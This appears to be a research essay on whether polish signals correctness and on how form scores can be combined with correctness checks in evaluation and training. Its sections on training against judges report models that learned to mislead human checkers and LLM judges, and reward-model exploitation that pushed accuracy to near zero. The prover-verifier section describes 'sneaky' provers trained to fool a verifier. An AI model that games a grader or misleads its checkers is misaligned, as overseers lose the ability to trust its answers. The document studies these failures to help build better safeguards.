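Mismatches also occur by accident. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found several in Lean code that AI systems had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. One is in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

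When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. The system can pass this test by proving the theorem with a different argument. In that case, Lean's acceptance is good evidence that the formal theorem is true, but not that the written argument is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. An expert can still check a particular theorem by reading its formal statement. The mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run these tests on that code.

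### How often the better argument has the better answer

An argument in ordinary prose depends on facts and unstated assumptions, so its form can't guarantee its conclusion. Form could still be useful if better arguments usually came with better answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this on problems with known solutions. Teams of volunteers had written 279 explanations of their answers to 17 problems, which ranged from syllogisms to working out where a photograph was taken. Raters saw two explanations for the same problem and chose the team that had justified its answer better.

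When two answers differed in accuracy, 218 untrained raters chose the explanation for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time. Six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The experts judged only nine of the problems, but on those nine they still scored about ten percentage points higher than the untrained raters.

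The averages hide large differences between problems. The last two columns of the table show how often each group chose the explanation with the more accurate answer.

| Problem | Share of teams' answers that were correct | Untrained raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning, first problem | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
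| Probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Critical reasoning, second problem | 86% | 36% | not tested |

Hardly any team got the probability problem right, and the experts did slightly worse than chance on it. Most teams got the second critical-reasoning problem right, but untrained raters usually preferred the explanation with the wrong answer. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these results, since only 17% of teams could identify the source of a mystery text, yet raters chose the better answer to that problem 74% of the time.

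These figures probably overstate how well form indicates a right answer, because the raters could also see the content. Explanations of the probability problem included an answer, such as 67%, so a rater who could do the calculation might simply have chosen an explanation with the right number.

A program that measures wording is closer to a form-only judge. Marcoci and colleagues found that an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.27 with the accuracy of its answer. How often untrained raters chose the explanation had a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy, and how often experts chose it had a correlation of 0.41. Word count was therefore a weak guide to accuracy, but the experts, who had read the full explanations, did not do far better.

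Form seems to help even less when the grader can't work out the answer. For the study by Krumdick and colleagues, financial professionals spent about an hour on each of 160 business and finance questions, writing the question and writing and checking a reference answer. They then marked the answers of six LLMs. Without the reference answers, LLM judges often failed to spot wrong answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. If wrong answers usually looked worse than right ones, the judges should have been able to spot them.

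Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helps little. GPT-4o used its own answers this way when it tried to pick the correct answer from a pair, on questions it had got wrong. Its agreement with professionals was only 0.16 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance. References written by the professionals largely solved the problem. With them, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge answers better than GPT-4o did without them.

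Test designers can also overlook mistakes in well-presented answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. The LLMs in this study date from 2024. Newer judges can answer more questions, so they should fail less often, but they may have the same weakness on those they can't.

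Code allows a cleaner test, because a programmer can change how a program looks without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program for each problem. They replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, or added a function the program never used. LLM judges then reasoned step by step about whether each program was correct. The table shows the results for two judges on the Python programs.

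| Judge | Version of the program | Correct programs judged correct | Incorrect programs judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | Long variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | Unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Long variable names | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unused function | 81.6% | 56.8% |

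Long names made both judges more likely to call a program correct, whether or not it was. With these names, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted almost half of the incorrect programs. The unused function made Gemini more lenient and GPT-4o stricter. Moon and colleagues suggest that extra complexity can look like either sophistication or clutter.

The biases remained when the researchers told judges to write test cases before giving a verdict. These judges are old too, and stronger ones may analyse short programs more reliably. But the judgments of form were also unreliable, because the random names made the code harder to read and should have lowered the judges' ratings.

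### When polish stops being a sign of care

Clear, precise writing used to take effort, so readers had reason to treat it as a sign of careful work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether this still holds for scientific papers. They used a detector to find preprints whose abstracts showed signs of AI assistance, and measured the writing's complexity from sentence and word length. As a rough measure of merit, they recorded whether a journal or conference had published each paper by June 2024.

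Among more than 260,000 preprints written since 2023, those written with AI assistance used more complex language on average. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI assistance, but a lower chance in papers written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. It also appeared for promotional language.

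A reader who judged answers by their complexity would therefore do slightly better than chance on the first group and worse than chance on the second. If the reader couldn't tell the groups apart, complexity would become less and less informative as AI assistance spread.

The study does not show that AI assistance makes research worse. Authors with weak results may rely on it more, and the detector misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The scores may also be lower partly because reviewers recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it. The data end in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about papers written with current models.

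Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will turn to authors' reputations as prose becomes less informative. This would bring back the bias that source blinding is supposed to remove.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that readers have good reason to care who chose the words. In a passage that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reprinted in July 2026, he says that an expert's choice of words reflects years of experience, including sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. Someone who merely approves a chatbot's draft tends to let an approximate word stand. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that its ideas deserve attention, even if an LLM had produced exactly the same words.

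Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. He is concerned with what to read and how closely to check it, since nobody has time to examine everything. One reader of the post described the same change in how they read difficult passages. Before AI, they had assumed that such a passage would make sense with enough effort, but they no longer assumed this when Claude had written it.

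Other readers questioned the implications for journals. Dale Miller thought that publication in a leading journal was such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity hardly mattered. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's wording is valuable but objected to requiring human authorship because, without a public way to verify it, editors would have to trust authors' promises or their own sense of what sounds human.

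### Training a model to please a judge

An author who asks a chatbot for help may unintentionally weaken the link between form and correctness. Training can weaken that link much further, because it reinforces whatever earns a high grade.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early demonstration that training can make a model's answers more convincing but no more correct. Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then asked people to check the models' answers within a few minutes. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

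LLM judges have since taken over much of this grading, and some reason at length before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such judges are safer to train against. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Ordinary judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. Liu and colleagues then trained three small language models to earn high scores from these judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

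Most models trained against ordinary judges eventually got full marks from them. The models' scores from gpt-oss-120b, the standard that the judges were supposed to represent, rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did giving an ordinary judge a marking scheme for each question.

Models trained against the best reasoning judges also kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to consistently mislead gpt-oss-120b instead of answering the questions well. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, but it still did not detect this.

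The same answers misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark, where this small model scored 89.6% for creative writing and the far more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The other two models in the experiment did not do as well on the benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on which model is trained.

The judges' ordinary test results before training did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b ended up giving low scores to models trained against the first judge and high scores to models trained against the second. A test on existing answers measures how well a judge grades text that hasn't been optimised to get high scores from it, but training soon produces text that has.

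The experiment included no correctness signal. Both the judge used in training and the stronger judge were language models, and people discovered the problem only by reading the answers. Those judges were at least instructed to consider accuracy. A form-only judge would presumably give less protection, since it must give full marks to a false answer that is well organised. Developers can also reward correctness, but only where someone can verify it.

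### Questions with no checkable answer

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual" for questions such as whether utilitarianism is true or which strategy will make advanced AI safe. These questions have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Cooper and colleagues think the arguments are easier to judge than the conclusions. For example, utilitarians and their opponents can often agree that an objection is important while disagreeing about whether it succeeds.

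The dataset contains 951 critiques of short positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central its target was, and then gave an overall rating.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques begin with nearly the same sentence, which grants that the argument is valid but denies that both premises are purely factual. According to the first critique, the moral claim is hidden in the first premise, and according to the second, it is hidden in the second premise.

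Three experts rated the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because a report of someone's belief is a plain fact. They rated the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its precision. Both critiques are clear, focused and confident, so a form-only grader would have little reason to rate them differently. A judge of arguments has to understand their content, even when nobody knows the answer to the larger question.

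*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model this kind of judgment by fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on the experts' ratings. On critiques left out of the training data, fine-tuning closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, 58 critiques written by AI had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of them, but to only 10% of the equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave no critique in either group such a high rating.

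Before training, Qwen may have overrated critiques written in the fluent, confident style of AI writing. If so, the training might only have taught it to rate that style lower. This is a real risk with this dataset, because the AI-written critiques are mostly weak, while the long ones by the researchers themselves are nearly always strong. (The experts did not see who had written each critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that AI authorship was often obvious.) The data may also exaggerate Qwen's original weakness, because the researchers deliberately included some critiques that earlier LLM judges had overrated.

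The researchers tested the judge on critiques that had been reworded without changing their content. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it hadn't just memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. It could still be using cues that remain after a rewrite, such as how a critique is organised.

Both the trained and the untrained model rated a rewritten critique almost the same as the original. This suggests that the untrained model was not misled by the exact wording either. It may have been responding to a confident structure or, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, to a plausible mistake.

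On critiques translated into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five ways of dividing the data. The original model's error on the translations was 0.098 for one of the five divisions, and longer training there reduced the judge's error from 0.084 to 0.055, so the researchers may have stopped training too early.

The judge's accuracy also measures only its agreement with a few people. Cooper alone supplied nearly two-thirds of the ratings in the original dataset. The researchers did not train another model against the judge, but they expect that such a model would find ways to exploit it. This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the judges had also agreed well with their standard before the training.

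### Can good reasoning habits replace verified answers?

An alternative is to find out which ways of reasoning give correct answers where people can check, and trust those methods where people can't. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attributes such a plan to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems with different approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuition and another to simple theories. The developers would see which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask it about philosophy.

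Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on competence, whether or not they agree with the systems' conclusions. The systems that did best would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people, and later AIs, being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The proposal resembles conclusion blinding, except that the philosophers would see the conclusion and have to set it aside. The experiments on political arguments suggest that this is difficult.

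Shulman's plan depends on whether good habits in one field are also good in another. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that they may not be, since success in science might depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

Marcoci and colleagues trained a program to predict an answer's accuracy from 121 features of its wording, such as comparisons and references to past cases. It predicted accuracy better than word count did for new explanations of problems it had trained on, but worse for problems it had not seen. The features that went with correct answers to some problems were a poor guide to accuracy on others. But word frequencies are a crude measure of how someone reasons, and the program had only nine problems to learn from.

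Evidence from LLMs is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were usually also better at ranking philosophical critiques. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. This suggests that what makes a model good at checkable tasks also helps with conceptual ones. But extended thinking, which has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4's error from 0.099 to 0.094 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the ability doesn't carry over to conceptual tasks.

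Newer models may benefit more from reasoning before rating. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it didn't.

Even if good habits carry over, they may not show that an answer is right. Careful reasoning can make a set of beliefs consistent without correcting the assumptions behind them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. He suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree. Such agreement would be strong evidence only if the AIs had reached it independently, and models that learn from much the same human writing may share its mistakes.

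## How can a form score be combined with a correctness check?

Good form can't show that an ordinary answer is right, so an evaluator who wants answers that are both right and clear needs a separate correctness check and a rule for combining the two scores. The rule determines whether polish can make up for a mistake, but no rule is safe if the correctness check tends to pass well-presented mistakes.

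### Four rules

Let c be the correctness score and f the form score, each between 0 and 1. A weighted sum adds them:

score = w_c·c + w_f·f

A product multiplies the correctness score c by the form score f. A gate gives an answer its form score if c reaches a pass mark, and 0 otherwise. Strict priority ranks answers by c and uses f only to break ties.

Suppose a question has three answers. A is correct and plain, B is wrong and polished, and C is correct and polished. The table shows the result for each answer under each rule. The sum weights correctness at 0.4 and form at 0.6.

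| Answer | c | f | Weighted sum | Product | Gate | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2nd |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 3rd |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1st |

Every rule puts C first, but the weighted sum puts the wrong answer, B, above A. To prevent this, the worst-presented right answer must outscore the best-presented wrong one:

w_c + w_f·f_min > w_f·f_max

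Rearranging gives a condition on the weights:

w_c > w_f·(f_max − f_min)

A weighted sum ranks answers in the same order as strict priority when the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on form times the range of the form scores. Here the form scores run from 0.3 to 1.0 and form has a weight of 0.6, so correctness needs a weight above 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the current weight of 0.4 is slightly too low. If form scores can take any value from 0 to 1, correctness needs a larger weight than form.

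Partial credit makes the condition much harder to meet. If c is the share of ten tests that a program passes, one extra test adds only 0.1 to c, so the weight on correctness must be more than ten times the weight on form. The other rules also start to give different rankings. A half-right answer with perfect form has a product of 0.5, which beats A's 0.3. Strict priority puts A first, but it also ranks an answer with a correctness score of 0.91 above one with 0.90, however badly written the first answer is, and a gap that small may be noise. A gate with a pass mark of 0.9 avoids both problems.

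The rules also differ when every answer to a question is wrong. Strict priority ranks the most polished one first. A gate gives them all 0, so the evaluator can see that none is worth accepting.

### When the check makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the correctness check is always right. Suppose instead that 30 of 100 answers are right, and that the checker fails 10% of the right answers and passes 10% of the wrong ones. It then passes 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 7 of the 34 passing answers, or about 21%, are wrong.

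The evaluator then keeps the best-presented half of the 34 passing answers. If the right and wrong answers are equally polished, this half should contain three or four of the seven wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers will stay at about 21%. But the checker may have passed some wrong answers because they were polished. If the better-presented half contains six of the seven, then 6 of the 17 answers kept are wrong, or 35%, compared with the 21% expected from choosing 17 passing answers at random.

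A gate's safety therefore depends on how independent the checker's errors are of form, which can matter more than the error rate. A checker that passed 15% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of correct ones, regardless of form, would pass about 36 answers, 29% of them wrong. Ranking those answers by form would not raise that percentage, so this checker would be safer than the more accurate one in the example.

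An LLM judge is a risky checker because form can sway its verdict. Moon and colleagues found that lengthening variable names alone made judges pass more incorrect programs. Using one LLM for both scores is riskier still. The evaluator can make the scores less dependent on each other by hiding form from the checker, for example by giving it only the final answer. Hiding content from the form grader and running a leakage test also help prevent one mistaken belief from raising both scores.

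Real checkers make different kinds of mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically.

| Checker | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible matching program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
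| LLM trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model with a low pass mark | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model with a high pass mark | 62.4% | 18.1% |

If 30 of 100 answers were right, the reward model with the low pass mark would pass about 28 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The matching programs would pass almost no wrong answers but would reject many right ones. Their errors also depend on form, though less dangerously. The strict program can reject a right answer because of its punctuation or a missing box, so a gate built on it would select for the expected notation as well as for correctness.

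### Adding form to the reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and the simplest way to train for both correctness and form is to add the two scores.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding only correct final answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

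language reward = words in the target language / all words

Reasoning with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.95 on an English question. DeepSeek added this score to the total without gating it on correctness, so a wrong answer could earn as much for its language as a right one. If a correct answer was worth 1, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English would tie with a right one reasoned entirely in Chinese, so the sum would not quite meet the condition above.

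The language reward did little harm when DeepSeek compared training with and without it. Mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly worse with the reward. A model can usually write in one language and still get the answer right, so the language and correctness rewards seldom conflict. A program also calculates the language score by counting words, so a confident tone can't inflate it.

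DeepSeek was more cautious with learned judgments of quality, and used no reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them. On general questions, it used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. It gave the helpfulness reward model only the closing summary of each answer, so that the scores would interfere less with the reasoning.

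In another experiment, *Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model to reason in the language of the question. Removing the reward for doing so raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. The form that users wanted came with lower accuracy, and rewarding correctness alone would not have produced that form.

### Giving credit for form only to right answers

Adding the scores works less well when the two goals compete. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Length is a simple aspect of form, and keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. One model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell at first.

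One remedy is to give length much less weight than correctness. When Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers. They saw a clear effect only when they cut it to 0.25.

This may seem puzzling, because weights of 1 and 0.5 meet the condition derived earlier, and no short wrong answer can outscore a long right one. But that condition covers only comparisons between right and wrong answers. On a hard question, every answer in a group may be wrong, and then length is all that separates them. A common training method called GRPO makes this worse, because it judges each answer relative to others for the same question:

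advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes two wrong answers, and the short one earns w, the weight on length, while the long one earns 0. The average is w/2 and the standard deviation is w/√2, so the advantages are about +0.71 and −0.71 for any positive w. Reducing the weight on length therefore doesn't change the advantages on such questions.

GRPO also loses information when it adds rewards together. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, so an answer that earns both gets 1.41. *Decomposer* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that turns written music into computer programs. It argues for separate advantages because the reward that varies most can dominate an ordinary sum, even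 when the weights are meant to give the others a substantial role.

Training still favored the easier goal after the rewards were separated, so Liu and colleagues also added a gate that allowed the length reward only for correct answers. A correct answer that was too long still earned the correctness reward, which it would not have earned under a pure gate. The table shows the AIME results for a seven-billion-parameter model.

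| Training | Right answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for right answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate made the model both more accurate and more concise than before training. Without the gate, the model became very concise but less accurate. The gate's 4.6-point gain in accuracy is uncertain, because this AIME test has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them. On four other mathematics tests, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The gate also made the weights more useful, since reducing the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers.

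### Using a second score to break ties

Developers can also build strict priority into a reward. Tao and colleagues do this in a method called HERO. A matching program first divides the answers to a question into passes and fails. A reward model then scores them all, and HERO squeezes its scores into a narrow band for each group:

reward for a fail = −α + 2α·s

reward for a pass = 1 − β + 2β·s

Here, s is the answer's position within its own group, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest. With α and β both set to 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can therefore reorder answers within a group but can't rank a failing answer above a passing one.

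Tao and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on 2,000 problems that the program could check. They tested it on ordinary mathematics problems and on a second set whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o marked the second set.

| Reward used in training | Ordinary tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Matching program alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
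| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without extra weight on some questions | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best of three weighted sums was hardly better than the matching program alone. The full version of HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but HERO beat the sums even without this weighting. The advantage was much smaller when the training problems were hard to check.

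Developers had trained the reward model in this experiment to assess mathematics, not just form, so it could recognise a nearly correct solution, or a correct one that the program had wrongly rejected. This probably explains why ranking the fails helped more than ranking the passes. A form-only score contains no such information, and using it to rank the fails would mostly teach a model to write more polished mistakes. Anyone adapting HERO to use a form-only score should therefore apply that score only to answers that pass.

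The matching program was essential. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model, on problems the program couldn't check, rewards kept rising but accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% to almost zero within 100 steps.

### Right answers with bad reasons

A correctness check usually covers only the final answer, which may have little to do with the reasoning before it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school-level arithmetic problems, each paired with the written working for a different problem. The models learned to produce working that belonged to other problems, but their final answers were still almost always right when a problem needed four operations or fewer, and right 82–96% of the time when it needed five, six or seven. Accuracy fell to 20% at fifteen operations, so the models could do without relevant working only on easy problems.

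An answer can give the right final number alongside orderly reasoning that is useless to a reader. It would pass the correctness gate, and a form-only grader might also give it full marks. If people are going to rely on the reasoning, the evaluator must also check that it addresses the question and supports the answer.

Judges can also be right for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that give reasons before choosing between two answers. They split human experts' explanations into separate points and had another LLM count how many each model had found. One task was to write short advertisements for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the expert preferred. o3 noticed that the other answer left out the game's name and exceeded the length limit, and it found three of the expert's four points. o3-mini found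 none and instead praised the chosen answer's layout and emojis.

Training a judge only to reach the right verdict can make this worse. When Wang and colleagues did so, the share of its reasons that concerned nothing but style rose from 3.8% to 26.2%. A judge like this is a poor gate, because its mistakes are likely to depend on form. They then trained a judge with a product:

reward = match with the experts' reasons × match with the experts' verdict

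Reasons that were only about style now made up 3.0% of the total. The judge also scored higher than the verdict-only version on two benchmarks, averaging 84.6% compared with 80.3%. When each judge was used to train another model, the judge trained with the product produced a better creative writer.

Wang and colleagues compared the product with weighted sums. A sum that weighted reasons at 0.8 and the verdict at 0.2 had a slightly higher benchmark average, 85.5%, but the judge's reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the product. These weights are far from meeting the earlier condition, since good reasons with a wrong verdict earned 0.8 and a right verdict with worthless reasons earned 0.2. Wang and colleagues don't report a contradiction rate for sums that put more weight on the verdict, so the product may not be the only rule that avoids the problem.

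The second score here measures reasons, which are content, so the system doesn't judge form alone. But it does suggest a way to build a correctness check that polish is less likely to mislead. The main obstacle is the amount of human work, because people have to write out their reasons for thousands of comparisons. LLMs can't yet replace them, as even the best models in the study found only about 40% of the experts' points.

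### Does clarity cost accuracy?

Developers can't rely on training for correctness to make a model's answers clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

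Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model in a kind of game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

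In theory, the game requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn a higher reward than any that doesn't, with persuasiveness to the verifier counting only after that. In practice, a gated reward, which follows this rule, worked worse than one that broke it by giving −1 to every solution of below-average persuasiveness, whether right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gate led the helpful and sneaky provers to develop different styles, which would have let the verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones by style without learning to find mistakes. They may also not have found the best settings for the gated version.

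The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as solutions from before the training, but it solved only about 60% of problems, while the model trained on correctness alone solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

One way to avoid the tax is to train separate models for correctness and legibility. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a solver to get answers right. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and penalized the translator for changing the final answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That last figure may understate the older method's accuracy, because its prover could not reason before writing its solution.

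The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. The penalty applied only to the final answer. As with proofs that AI systems translate into Lean, the rewritten argument may differ from the solver's, so it can help a reader check the answer without showing how the solver reached it.

Evidence from other models suggests that the tax varies a great deal. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They showed two much weaker models increasingly long openings of each piece, from the first few percent to the whole, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B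 was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the three most accurate at 70%, ranked first. These existing models differed in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that making one of them clearer would make it less accurate.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that the conflict is unavoidable. They define language drift as the distance between a model's output and human language:

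drift = average over prompts x of KL(human text given x ‖ model's text given x)

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher expected reward. They suggest this may explain why R1 lost some performance when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language.

The proof supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. The model with the highest reward gives the most likely answer every time, while human writers give a variety of answers, including wrong ones. By this definition, a model moves away from human language just by being right more consistently. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the proof could come from the answers, with no change in the wording of the reasoning. They also point out that the proof doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose under a given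 limit. On many tasks, keeping the reasoning readable could reduce the reward very little.

In experiments with tasks that were new to the model, reinforcement learning changed the model's language more than training on written examples did. Developers who train models on unfamiliar tasks therefore have the most reason to reward clarity explicitly or add a translator.

### Ranking, training and flagging

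An evaluator can use a form score to rank finished answers, to train a model, or only to decide which answers people should read. A score that helps in one of these uses can do harm in another.

The simplest method is ranking. A chatbot might write several answers, discard those that fail the check, and show the user the clearest of the rest. The answers don't change in response to the score, so the main danger is that choosing polished answers can select more wrong ones, as in the earlier example, where their share rose from 21% to 35%. Choosing from more candidates increases this danger, because the most polished answer out of a thousand is more likely to be an unusual case that wrongly passed the check.

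Training is riskier because the answers change, and the checker's error rate may rise as the model learns to make mistakes the checker misses. The safest setup uses one program to check correctness and another to measure form, as with Liu and colleagues' length limit. If a learned judge has to score form, developers can restrict it to answers that pass and use it only late in training, as DeepSeek did with its preference rewards. They can also have people periodically mark a random sample of passing answers to see whether the share of wrong ones is rising.

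With flagging, the form score changes nobody's grade. In the earlier example, 7 of the 34 answers that passed were wrong, and 6 of those 7 were in the better-presented half. Suppose people have time to read 17 answers and catch every mistake in them.

| Which passing answers people read | Mistakes they remove | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21% |
| The worse-presented half | 1 | 18% |
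| A random half | 3.5 on average | 11% |
| The better-presented half | 6 | 4% |

The link between polish and error, which made ranking dangerous, makes it more efficient to flag answers for review. But the evaluator first has to know whether the wrong answers that pass the check tend to be polished or plain, which they can learn by having people mark a random sample. In this example, sending the untidy answers for review, as many people would do, is worse than choosing at random.

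Real reviewers will miss some mistakes, and polished writing may mislead them just as it misled the checker. Kirchner and colleagues' reviewers had 45 seconds per solution, too little time to find a subtle error. Reviewers of flagged answers need more time and, where possible, a reference answer or a tool for checking the steps.

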